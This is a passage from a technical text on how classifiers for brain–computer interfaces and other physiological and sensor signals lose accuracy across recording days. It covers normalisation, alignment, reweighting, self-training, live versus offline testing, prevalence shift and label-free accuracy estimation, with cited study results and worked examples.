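A classifier trained on one day gives the two features equal weight because they are equally informative that day. It is 92 per cent accurate on the training day, but the offset lowers its accuracy by 8 points on other days. A classifier trained on many days gives the first feature half the weight of the second, because the first varies more across those days. The first feature is still worth using because it carries information about the class. Subtracting each day's mean removes the offset completely if the two classes are equally common every day.

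### More days or more observations?

In experiments on estimating mental workload from physiological signals, training on sessions from several days also improved accuracy. Much of the improvement came from the variety of days rather than the larger amount of data.

Xu and colleagues designed AESSI to recognise silent speech on a new day without any calibration. Twenty-four people silently mouthed 25 everyday Mandarin sentences while 18 electrodes around their ears recorded a mixture of muscle and brain signals. The researchers applied the electrodes afresh for each of the 44 sessions. Each session included every sentence ten times in a varied order, so a classifier could not identify the sentence by recognising the session. Six people had at least three sessions, and their last session was used as the test. The table shows the average accuracy; chance is 4 per cent.

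| Earlier sessions from the same person | Without other people's sessions | With all other people's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% |
| One | 13% | 74% |
| Two | 35% | 89% |
| All | – | 92% |

Adding a second session from the same person to the training data raised accuracy by 15 to 22 points. But the second session also increased that person's training data from 200 sentences to 400, and it was closer in time to the test. Training on 100 sentences from each of the two sessions would have shown how much of the gain came from having a second day.

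Other people's recordings helped even more, and they also improved accuracy on sentences they did not include. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues first trained the network on other people's recordings of ten of the sentences, then on all of the person's own earlier sessions. Accuracy on the other 15 sentences was 76 per cent, compared with 51 per cent after training on the person's sessions alone. The network may have learned which parts of the signal stay the same when electrode placement changes.

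An extra training step raised AESSI's accuracy from 74 to 90 per cent. A "teacher" network first learns to recognise the sentences. A second network then receives the same recordings with some moments and frequencies blanked out, and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the complete recording. This makes it less likely to rely on a few details that may look different next time. The second network is then trained on the labels. Random distortions of the training data, such as small shifts in time, raised accuracy further to 92 per cent. The best of six older networks scored 42 per cent without either aid, so it is fairer to compare it with AESSI's 74 per cent.

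Xu and colleagues report no same-day score, so the exact loss is unknown, but it can't be more than 8 points. Five of the six people came back for a live test at least three weeks after their last recording. AESSI, now trained on all their earlier sessions, recognised 245 of 250 sentences, or 98 per cent. Treating the five people as the independent units gives a 95 per cent interval of about 94 to 100 per cent.

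Old sessions remain useful even when there is a recent one. In *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues (2025) reanalysed recordings of 61 people who steered a cursor left or right by imagining hand movements, in 7 to 11 sessions each. For each person, they trained a network on the other 60 people, fine-tuned it on that person's earlier sessions and tested it on the next one. Accuracy averaged 75.1 per cent when they fine-tuned the original network on the latest session alone, and 78.8 per cent when they used all earlier sessions and continued each time from the previous version of the network. More sessions again meant more data, but Wimpff and colleagues also point out that a single session can be unrepresentative, for example if the person was not concentrating.

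### Features that don't reveal the session

A network can also learn to avoid features that differ between sessions. *ALIGN* does this for attempted speech. An encoder turns the neural recording into features, and a phoneme classifier uses them to predict speech sounds. A session classifier uses the same features to tell labelled training sessions from later, unlabelled ones, much like the day classifier described earlier. During training, the session classifier gets better at this task while the encoder changes so as to make the task harder. The encoder's weights move in the direction that reduces

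L_phoneme − λ L_session,

where each L is the loss (a measure of error) of one classifier, and λ sets how strongly the encoder has to hide the session.

The researchers trained the network on 12 labelled days from one participant and unlabelled data from four later days. On those four days, hiding the session lowered the phoneme error rate from 32.0 to 26.3 per cent. On the first of seven later test days, the word error rate was 47 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an ordinary transformer. Part of the improvement over the transformer comes from stretching and compressing the training recordings in time to imitate slower and faster speech. The method needs no data from the test day, but it needs recordings from some days after the last labelled one. The researchers also used labels from the four days to choose between versions of the network.

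### Normalising the new session and reweighting the old ones

The simplest use of unlabelled data is to normalise each session by its own mean and standard deviation. EEG researchers often also correct for differences between sessions in how the electrodes' signals vary together. Wimpff and colleagues use Euclidean alignment, which multiplies each session's recording by the inverse square root of its average covariance matrix, so that every session has the same average covariance.

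How much normalising helps depends on what has changed. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein et al., 2025) analysed 73 sessions recorded over five years from a man with a spinal cord injury, who moved a cursor by attempting hand movements. In one example, updating each electrode's mean raised an old decoder's R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In another, the electrodes' preferred directions (the movement directions in which they recorded the most spikes) had changed, and the old decoder scored −0.02 even with updated means, while a new decoder reached 0.53.

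Another option is to leave the new data unchanged and give more weight to the training data that resemble them. *Sliced‑Wasserstein Importance Weighting for Robust Brain-Computer Interface Speech Decoding* (Cowan and Linderman, 2025) measures the resemblance with the sliced Wasserstein distance. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate for a single feature but slow for hundreds. The sliced version projects the data onto many directions, calculates the distance along each and averages the results. Weighting the decoder's training data this way cut the phoneme error rate from 0.296 to 0.169 on the first session after training, and the error stayed almost as low over the next three.

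Reweighting can help only if some earlier data resemble the new session. It also reduces the effective amount of training data. If one of five equally long training days gets 60 per cent of the weight and the other four get 10 per cent each, the effective amount is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5 days.

### Aligning the new day's neural activity with the old

Alignment transforms the new recordings so that an old decoder can read them. One linear method relies on the fact that neurons in the motor cortex are not independent. A few shared patterns, called factors, account for much of the activity on a large array of electrodes. If some electrodes lose their neurons, the others may still be enough to reconstruct the factors. The method has six steps:

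1. Fit a factor analysis to the old day's recording, X₁ = L₁F₁ + E₁. X₁ has one row per electrode and one column per time step, F₁ contains the activity of perhaps ten factors, and E₁ is noise. L₁ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each electrode reflects each factor.
2. Train the decoder to predict movement from F₁, using the old day's labels.
3. Fit X₂ = L₂F₂ + E₂ to the new day's unlabelled recording. The new factors may be rotated relative to the old ones, because L₂F₂ = (L₂O)(OᵀF₂) for any rotation matrix O, so every rotation fits the data equally well.
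4. Leave out the electrodes whose loadings changed most between the two days.
5. For the remaining electrodes, find the rotation that brings the new loadings closest to the old ones:

   O = argmin ‖L₁ − L₂O‖², subject to OᵀO = I.

Finding the matrix O is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of L₂ᵀL₁, then O = UVᵀ. The old decoder then takes OᵀF₂ as input.

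For example, suppose three electrodes have loadings of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on two factors, and on the new day their loadings are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). A quarter turn makes all three match, so the electrodes still record the same activity and only the axes have changed. If the third electrode's new loadings were (2, −1) instead, no rotation would match all three, and the method would work better without that electrode.

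Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, found that this alignment restored monkeys' good control of a brain–computer interface across several days and could outperform supervised recalibration. *Stabilization of Brain-Machine Interface Systems via Alignment to Baseline* reports that the method did not help with recordings from a person on days far apart, but did help when the researchers averaged the loadings over several old days. This also suggests that a single day is a poor basis for working with data from another.

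#### Adversarial alignment

A rotation can correct only a simple kind of change. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) used neural networks to learn more flexible transformations. A generator network transforms the new day's spike rates, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish the result from real recordings of the old day. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can hardly distinguish the transformed rates from the real ones. The old decoder then receives the transformed rates.

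Many transformations could make the two days indistinguishable to a discriminator, including some that scramble the information about movement. Cycle-GAN therefore trains a second generator that maps the old day onto the new one, and penalises the two generators if a recording doesn't return to its original form after passing through both. An earlier method from the same laboratory, ADAN, has only one generator, and its discriminator uses the part of the activity that a few shared factors can't explain.

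Ma and colleagues tested these methods on six monkeys and five tasks, in datasets covering about 30 to 100 days. The table shows results from one day after the original training, measured as how far the old decoder's R² fell below that of a decoder retrained on the new day. On the original training day, R² was about 0.72.

| Method | Six monkeys, task periods only | One monkey, continuous recording |
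|---|---|---|
| Cycle-GAN | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ADAN | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Factor analysis with Procrustes | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The loss grew with time for all three methods. Cycle-GAN needed little data. For the monkey with the longest dataset, it lost an average of 0.10 when trained on 20 trials from a new day, while the linear method lost 0.20 even with 120 trials.

The results for the two adversarial methods are probably slightly inflated, because labels from the new day were used to choose which version of each network to report. Ma and colleagues did this with networks trained for 400 rounds, and Lyu and colleagues also used new-day labels to choose the version of NeuroLens they reported.

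### Why alignment can fail even when the distributions match

Alignment makes the features of two days look alike, on the assumption that they then mean the same thing. In the longest dataset, Cycle-GAN matched them almost perfectly, reducing the difference between two days from 24 times the difference between parts of a single day to 1.5 times. The old decoder still lost about 0.06 in R² on average.

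Under concept shift, a perfect match between two days' distributions can be wrong for every observation. Suppose a monkey reaches equally often in eight directions, and the neural activity for these directions forms a ring. Turning the ring by 45 degrees puts each direction where its neighbour was, so the two days have the same distribution, but the decoder gets every reach wrong. The linear method avoids this as long as enough electrodes still record the same neurons, because their loadings fix the angle. Wilson and colleagues suspect that it fails over long gaps partly because too few such electrodes remain. If the change is in the labels, as with a new annotator, the features contain nothing to align.

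A different mix of behaviours also causes errors in these methods, just as it distorts a day's mean. In the original one-feature example, subtracting the mean lowers accuracy from 84 to 62 per cent if the new day has no offset but class A makes up 90 per cent of the data. Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) describe a related family of alignment methods as the state of the art for EEG, but only when the class shares stay constant.

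More flexible methods don't solve this. If a mouse sleeps more on the new day, a discriminator can identify that day from the extra sleep, and a generator can remove the difference only by making some of the sleep look like waking. In an experiment on a drug that makes mice sleepy, alignment could erase part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Removing information about the session during training carries the same risk if behaviours are more common in some sessions than others.

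A partial remedy is to estimate the alignment from periods when the animal does much the same thing every day, such as a short standard task, and then apply it to the rest of the recording. Ma and colleagues used only task periods in their main analysis. They still suspect that some of the remaining loss occurred because the monkeys changed how they performed the task, since different muscle activity can produce the same hand position. No alignment can make up for muscle activity outside the range of an old decoder's training data, because the decoder never learned to predict it.

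### Recalibrating with a few labels

Labels from the new day avoid most of these problems, and often a few are enough. In the example with one feature, a threshold from a single other day gives an average accuracy of 72 per cent. Setting the threshold midway between one labelled observation of each class from the new day gives 79 per cent, and using five of each gives 83 per cent, close to the maximum of 84. A change in class shares has little effect on the result, because each class's mean is estimated separately. Short labelled recordings also recovered much of the loss for the neckband and the gas sensors, but one labelled repetition per gesture recovered little of it for the muscle recordings in DB6.

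A complex classifier usually needs more data from the new day. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier around-ear interface, by Inoue and colleagues, that recognises 64 silently spoken words. Healthy participants first had to say every word ten times on the day of the test. At the pace of AESSI's recording sessions, those 640 trials would take more than an hour.

### Self-training and how it goes wrong

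In self-training, a classifier labels the new recordings and then learns from those labels. This can correct an offset. If the classes are equally common, the classifier can label the day's observations, move its threshold to the midpoint between the two groups' means, and repeat. The threshold gradually approaches the correct position.

But retraining a classifier on its own labels can also make it less accurate. On the day with 90 per cent class A and no offset, many of the observations that the classifier assigns to B belong to A. They lower the mean of the group labelled B, which lowers the threshold and puts even more of class A on the wrong side. Accuracy falls from 84 to 79 per cent after one round and eventually settles at 66 per cent. If the two classes have swapped places, self-training keeps the threshold at 0 and the accuracy at 16 per cent, because the classifier's own labels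 agree perfectly with its mistaken rule.

Self-training works better when outside knowledge corrects the labels first. In the speech experiments of *ALIGN*, a language model turns the decoder's output into a likely sentence, and the phonemes of that sentence become the new labels. After each sentence, the decoder takes one small learning step on 64 slightly altered copies of the recording. If the decoder gets too many phonemes wrong, the language model produces a plausible but incorrect sentence, and the decoder learns from it.

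The table shows word error rates with self-training for a participant with only five labelled training days. Self-training began on the first test day, 71 days after the last labelled training day.

| Days since the last labelled day | Ordinary recurrent network | *ALIGN* |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 51% | 45% |
| 84 | 87% | 66% |
| 86 | 99% | 72% |

The ordinary network's error rose by 12 points in the last two days. The signals may have changed, but accumulated errors in the labels are a likely cause. For the participant in the earlier *ALIGN* experiment, an ordinary transformer with self-training had a word error rate of 56 per cent on the first test day and over 90 per cent from the second day on. *ALIGN* stayed between 29 and 33 per cent, presumably because it started with fewer errors and so gave the language model more correct output to work from.

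### Five years of recordings from one person

Wilson and colleagues developed a form of self-training for cursor control that relies on people usually steering towards the same target for a while. The method divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid of possible targets. It assumes that the target rarely changes from one 20-millisecond step to the next, and that the cursor moves roughly towards it, with more scatter in direction at close range. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, then finds the most probable sequence of targets. The decoder learns from these inferred targets, with more weight on those inferred with greater certainty. The weighting helped with this man's data but made results worse for a second participant.

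The team compared this method with ADAN and with factor analysis plus Procrustes on pairs of sessions. They trained a decoder on the earlier session, recalibrated it without labels on part of the later one, and tested it on the rest. All three methods performed alike, with median scores of 0.89 to 0.91 relative to supervised recalibration. Updating the means alone gave 0.78. But this comparison covers only 239 of the more than 2,600 possible pairs of the 73 sessions, selected because updating the means already worked fairly well on them. All three methods did badly on pairs far apart in time.

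The reason is that the electrodes' preferred directions changed quickly. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the weights of decoders trained on different days, where 0 degrees means the weights are the same up to scale and 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. They estimated that the cosine of this angle shrinks by about 9% a day, which gives an angle of 59 degrees after a week, 74 after two weeks and 87 after a month. Beyond about 90 degrees, none of the methods worked. This participant's signals may be unusually unstable, since other researchers have found that fixed decoders kept working in monkeys for hundreds of days.

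#### Many small updates instead of one large one

Over a single day, the same estimate gives a change of only about 24 degrees. Wilson and colleagues therefore tried chained updates, in which each day's recalibration starts from the previous day's result. They tested this in a simulation of a person controlling a cursor for 60 days, with drift matched to the real recordings. The table shows the average time to reach a target on the last day.

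| Decoder | One update, from day 0 to day 60 | Updated every day |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred targets | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Targets inferred only from selections | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Factor analysis with Procrustes | 8.6 s | About 3 s |
| Supervised recalibration | – | 1.5 s |

A decoder that never changed took 9.6 seconds. Chained alignment was much better than a single alignment, but it took twice as long as supervised recalibration, and in some simulated sessions it left the cursor uncontrollable. Each daily rotation has a small error, and the errors accumulate when the rotations are combined. If each rotation is off by an independent 5 degrees, the total error after 60 days is typically about 5 × √60, or 39 degrees, and nothing in the method reduces it.

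Self-training can undo earlier errors because the user sees the cursor and corrects its course. If it veers left, the user steers right, and the path still ends near the intended target. The inferred target is therefore more accurate than the decoder that moved the cursor. Stored recordings contain no such corrections, which helps explain why the same method failed on them when the gap between sessions was long.

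The five-year recordings only tested single updates between pairs of days, although the paper's abstract presents them as evidence that self-training can work over the long term. The evidence for chained updates comes from the simulation, which assumed steady drift with little variation from day to day, and from a live test with the same participant on six days over four weeks. In the live test, self-training kept the cursor usable without labels after the first day and outperformed both the linear alignment and a fixed decoder with updated means. Its advantage was greatest when the signals differed most from those of the first day.

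With the fixed decoder, the average time to reach a target improved from 6.8 seconds on day 14 to 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because the neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. It may therefore be worth keeping old decoders and trying them again before recalibrating.

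## Does a held-out-day score predict performance in real use?

A held-out-day score predicts performance in real use if the test days are a fair sample of the days of use, meaning that every day of use has the same chance of being chosen as a test day. Laboratories can't sample future days, so they have to judge whether those days will resemble the ones they tested.

If the same kinds of day will occur in use but in different proportions, the score is easy to correct by reweighting the accuracy for each kind of day. Suppose a classifier is 85 per cent accurate on dry days and 65 per cent on humid ones, and the test covers four dry days and one humid day. The average is 81 per cent. If half the days of use will be humid, the laboratory should expect 75 per cent, although its figure for humid days comes from a single day. Reweighting cannot correct the score if the test included no humid days.

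### One project, one season

The test days of a project usually share a site, a season, a team and a set of equipment, so the spread of the daily scores doesn't measure the effect of these shared conditions. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 0.08 between days within a project and also 0.08 between projects. The mean of five days from one project then estimates the average over many projects with a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.08²/5) = 0.088. Testing on 50 days lowers it only to 0.081. The interval for a further day, calculated earlier from five scores, applies only to days in the same project.

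In the cattle study, balanced accuracy with all sensors fell from 0.93 in one summer to 0.62 in the next. Equipment and people can matter as much as the season. For *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) walked through a historic silver mine in Germany with smartphones that recorded the Earth's magnetic field, which the ore distorts differently in each place. A neural network used up to 14 seconds of recording to identify the walking direction and the stretch of gallery, which was about 25 metres long. The team trained 112 versions of the network under each of three data splits. The table gives the median macro precision, which is precision averaged equally across classes.

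| Test recordings | Macro precision |
|---|---|
| Random windows from the training recordings | 0.99 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.80 |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.53 |

Part of the first drop occurs because a random split puts overlapping, nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets. This overlap can't explain the second drop. A held-out-day test with the usual phone and walker would have missed the effect of changing either one. But the campaign had only two walkers, so the loss for a third person could be quite different.

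### Time since training

A test soon after training cannot distinguish bounded drift from cumulative drift, so it is weak evidence of accuracy a year later. A laboratory with a long archive can simulate a long gap by leaving recent months out of the training data. *Making brain–machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* (2016) did this with two monkeys that moved a cursor with their brain signals. The researchers withheld the latest several months and tested three types of decoder on six later days. Only a recurrent network trained on many earlier datasets stayed usable on all six. The six days fell within one or two weeks, so the experiment shows the effect of a long gap but not how the loss of accuracy grows with time.

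### When a behaviour becomes rarer

Laboratories often test classifiers on recordings with plenty of the behaviour they care about, such as fighting, because labelling hours of video in which it never occurs takes a lot of work. In real use, the behaviour may be much rarer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for finding early cancer in the oesophagus, lists sample selection and season among the common causes of such shifts in prevalence.

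Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 (it finds 90 per cent of fights) and a specificity of 0.95 (it rejects 95 per cent of everything else). The table shows how it would classify 1,000 observations.

| | Fights are 20% | Fights are 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 200 | 20 |
| Fights found | 180 | 18 |
| Other observations | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Positive calls that are right | 180/220 = 82% | 18/67 = 27% |
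| Accuracy | 94% | 95% |

In general, if π is the share of fights,

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, so its balanced accuracy stays at 92.5 per cent. Its accuracy rises slightly, but almost three quarters of its positive calls are now wrong because fights make up only 2 per cent of the data. To keep a precision of 82 per cent at that rate, it would need a specificity of 99.6 per cent.

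The classifier also calls 6.7 per cent of the observations fights, more than three times the true share. If the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) are still the same as in the test, the researcher can correct this:

true share = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a general form of this correction, Black Box Shift Estimation, which needs only unlabelled new data and a table of the classifier's past errors. The method assumes that each class still looks the same in the new data. When a behaviour is rare, even a small violation of this assumption can cause a large error. If the true share is 2 per cent and the false-alarm rate has risen from 5 to 6 per cent, the corrected share comes out at 3.2 per cent.

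Prevalence shift can also distort a comparison between two methods. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the positive class was more common in the new population of a diabetes dataset, and one method seemed to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set the baseline's threshold using the training population.

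### A fall of 47 points underground

Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months after the training recordings and tested the old networks unchanged. They used a phone that was not yet on sale at the time of those recordings, and a walker whose earlier recordings they had used only for testing. The table covers only networks whose input was the three components of the magnetic field as the phone measures them. Each score is a median over 63 networks.

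| Test | Macro precision |
|---|---|
| Original campaign, new person and phone, 95 classes | 0.656 |
| After 34 months, averaged over all 95 classes | 0.187 |
| After 34 months, averaged over the 42 classes present | 0.422 |
| Same, with adjacent stretches counted as correct | 0.636 |

Half of the score's apparent 47.0-point fall, from 0.656 to 0.187, comes from the averaging. The team could enter only part of the mine, so 53 of the 95 classes (a class is a stretch and a walking direction) were absent from the retest. Any prediction of an absent class is wrong, so its precision counts as zero however good the network is. The score is 0.422 over the 42 classes present, and averaging over all 95 lowers it by 23.5 points, to 0.422 × 42/95 = 0.187.

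Counting a prediction of the adjacent stretch as correct removes another 21.4 points of the loss, leaving 2.1 points. The original markers were gone, and the team had placed many of them by counting steps, so it could only roughly reconstruct their positions. As a result, a correct prediction near a boundary could count as an error.

But the magnetic field could have changed enough to lower the score by far more than 2 points. Counting neighbouring stretches as correct also accepts real mistakes, which the original score of 0.656 did not do. In two configurations examined more closely, slightly less than 28 per cent of the misclassified windows were assigned to an adjacent stretch, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. Half of the errors were at least four stretches away. Platte and colleagues therefore think only an upper limit of about 23 points is defensible, the difference between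 0.656 and 0.422.

Even this limit may be too low, because with 53 classes absent, the network had fewer places to mistake for one of the remaining 42, which tends to raise their precision. The retest consisted of two walks with one phone, so it can't separate the effect of time from that of the phone.

Leaving out the absent classes also means that predictions of unreachable places no longer count as errors. These made up 18 per cent of all predictions for the input in the table. A second type of input had 41 per cent and still scored 0.355, slightly more than a third, which had only 12 per cent and scored 0.340. Plain accuracy was lower for the second input (23 per cent) than for the third (31 per cent). A score over the classes present should therefore come with the share of predictions that fall outside them.

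### When the user can see the output

A test on stored recordings is open-loop, which means that the classifier's output does not affect the data that follow. A program that labels old videos of mice is also open-loop in use, so the test is realistic in this respect. But steering a cursor with brain signals is closed-loop, because the person sees where the cursor goes and reacts, so the classifier's output influences its next input.

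Suppose a decoder rotates every intended direction by 20 degrees, and the target is 10 centimetres away. On a stored recording, the decoded cursor travels 10 centimetres in the wrong direction and ends 2 × 10 × sin 10° = 3.5 centimetres from the target. A live user who keeps aiming at the target from the cursor's current position will reach it, because each small movement brings the cursor closer by cos 20°, or 94 per cent, of its length. The path is 10 / cos 20° = 10.6 centimetres long, so at the same cursor speed the user takes only 6 per cent longer than with a perfect decoder.

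FALCON's scores are all open-loop. In the human reach-and-grasp recordings, for example, the participant attempted cued movements and could not correct errors. Karpowicz and colleagues warn that models may score well on the benchmark by exploiting the regular structure of the trials, even if this does not improve real control.

#### Good offline, poor live

In *Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks*, Deo, Willett and colleagues (2024) found that a decoder that scored well on held-out data gave poor cursor control in live use. They recorded from electrodes in a paralysed man's motor cortex while he attempted to follow two cursors that moved by themselves. Every trial had the same sequence of preparing, moving and resting. On held-out data, a recurrent network decoded velocities that correlated with the target velocities at 0.90 for the right hand and 0.83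 for the left. In live use, the cursor moved in pulses like those in the training trials, and the man couldn't make smooth corrections. He had to attempt a whole new movement each time.

The team then cut the training data into snippets of 200 to 800 milliseconds, stretched or compressed them, and shuffled their order. A network trained on the altered data scored slightly lower offline but reached targets faster in live use. A laboratory choosing between the two networks by offline score would have picked the slower one. The result comes from one participant, but the cause, a calibration task with a fixed rhythm, is common.

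#### Poor offline, good live

By contrast, a decoder did better in live use than on recorded data in *Intracortical brain-computer interface for navigation in virtual reality in macaque monkeys* (Saussus, De Schrijver and colleagues, 2026). Monkeys steered a sphere or an avatar through a virtual world, using a decoder trained on about seven minutes of brain activity recorded while they watched movements. In the basic task, three monkeys reached the target in 64 to 83 per cent of trials. For two of them, the researchers later ran the same decoder on the stored brain activity from these sessions, and it reached the target less often.

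Saussus and colleagues suspect that timing contributed to the gap between live and offline results. In live use, the picture responded to the decoder's commands after a delay that varied from 50 to 100 milliseconds, while the replay updated exactly every 50 milliseconds. A slightly different path is enough to spoil a replay, because the stored brain activity contains corrections for errors on the original path. The researchers also believe that the monkeys adapted to the decoder. The monkey with the larger gap improved within more of its sessions, which fits this explanation, but a comparison of two animals is weak evidence.

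#### Forty-eight people and a simulated implant

Few people have implants, so Alcolea, Ma and colleagues simulated one in *Less is more* (2025). Forty-eight people wore a glove that measured the angles of their finger joints. A neural network turned these angles into artificial firing rates of motor neurons, which a decoder used to move a cursor. Each person used one of four decoders on four visits and tried to hit 64 targets per visit. The average number of hits ranged from 17 with the worst decoder to 59 with the best.

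The researchers measured offline accuracy by how closely the decoded paths matched the cursor that people had followed during calibration. This accuracy did not correlate with the number of live hits (r = −0.03, p = 0.72). But they calculated it on data also used to fit the decoder, so it was not a held-out score. Pooling visits from all four decoders may also have hidden a correlation within each one. The best decoder chose from nine fixed velocities, so its paths were jagged, unlike those of the smooth training cursor, but apparently easy to steer.

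Results for other signals are mixed. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* cites a study of muscle signals in which offline and live performance were also almost unrelated, and people with poor offline scores still had good control. *Real-Time Navigation in Google Street View® Using a Motor Imagery-Based BCI* found no significant difference between average offline and live accuracy for imagined hand movements, but individual accuracy ranged from 42 to 85 per cent offline and from 35 to 100 per cent live. Laboratories should therefore run the held-out-day test live for any system that the user steers, as the 2016 experiment with the two monkeys did.

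### Checks during use

Conditions can change after any test, so users need to keep checking the classifier. The easiest check is an alarm that compares new inputs with old ones, for example by using the classifier described earlier that tells recording days apart. The alarm needs no labels, but a harmless change such as a new lamp can set it off. If it runs daily with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it will also go off about 18 times a year even if nothing changes.

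#### Estimating accuracy without labels

Most classifiers give each answer a probability, called its confidence. If these probabilities are correct, the average confidence equals the accuracy. In the worked example with two classes and one feature, both are 84 per cent on the training day. On a day when the signal is 2 higher, accuracy drops to 58 per cent, but average confidence rises to 91 per cent because more observations lie far from the threshold.

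Importance weighting reweights the old labelled data to resemble the new data, then calculates accuracy on the reweighted data. The speech decoder described earlier used the same kind of reweighting for training. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, this method usually assumes that p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, has not changed. Here it has changed, so importance weighting would also give 91 per cent.

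*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a larger unlabelled sample describes the new input distribution, p(x), more precisely but cannot show which labels go with those inputs. Any estimate of performance made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, compared two such assumptions on 71 hourly radar recordings of the sea off the Chinese coast. They trained each of eight networks on a single recording to detect buoys, ships and simulated targets, and estimated its error rate on the other 70. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points, giving equal weight to recordings with low and high error rates.

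| Estimate based on | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32 | 38 |
| Share of answers below a confidence threshold | 27 | 31–32 |
| Class shares in the training data | 4 | 10 |
| Same, with a threshold | 2 | 6 |

The confidence-based estimates were worst for recordings where the networks made many errors, because the networks' confidence stayed high there. The better methods compare the network's outputs with the class shares in the training data. In a simple version, if a classifier assigns 92 per cent of observations to class B and only half of the observations can belong to B, at least 42 per cent of its answers are wrong. This happens in the worked example at an offset of 2, where the estimate is correct.

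These methods work only if the class shares stay the same, which was probably roughly true of radar recordings of the same stretch of sea over three days. If fights fall from 20 to 2 per cent of the data, the simple version estimates an 18 per cent error rate even for a perfect classifier. In an experiment on whether a drug reduces fighting, researchers using it would mistake the drug's effect for classifier error. The simple version also misses errors that cancel out. If equal numbers of A and B are mislabelled as each other, the shares still match and the estimated error is zero.

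Confidence can work better when only the recording equipment changes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) built a tool called MOVAL that uses labelled data from the original setting to correct the confidence separately for each class. Across three image-classification tasks, its estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points, but its estimates of sensitivity were off by 16 points and those of precision by 24. Precision is also the measure that falls most when a class becomes rare. Of the 197 shifts tested, 190 were artificial distortions of photographs and only seven were real changes, all of them skin images from other collections.

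MOVAL assumes that annotators label the new data the same way and that the data come from a similar population. It works best when the class proportions are similar too. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend checking its estimates against a small labelled sample if the shift may be severe.

#### Labelling a little, regularly

Estimating accuracy from a labelled random sample requires the fewest assumptions. The sample has to cover the whole period of interest, and the annotator has to apply the same definitions as before. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±5.5 points if the observations are spread over many days.

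For rare behaviours, sampling from the classifier's positive calls gives a better estimate of precision than sampling at random. If fights make up 2 per cent of the data, 200 random observations contain about four fights and 13 positive calls. Labelling 100 positive calls instead estimates the precision of 27 per cent to within about 9 percentage points. Missed fights are much harder to find. In the example with 1,000 observations, only two of the 933 negative calls are fights, so a sample of 500 negative calls would contain about one.

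Recent methods try to estimate a classifier's performance from few labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks a gradual shift by matching each batch of unlabelled data with the one before, and collects labels where its estimate is most uncertain. Matching successive batches suits a slowly drifting sensor better than an electrode that has just been put back in a different place. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled observations and the scores of several classifiers. This gave much better estimates than the labelled sample alone, but in these experiments the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution. Labels from last year's test days would not meet that condition if the signals have drifted since.
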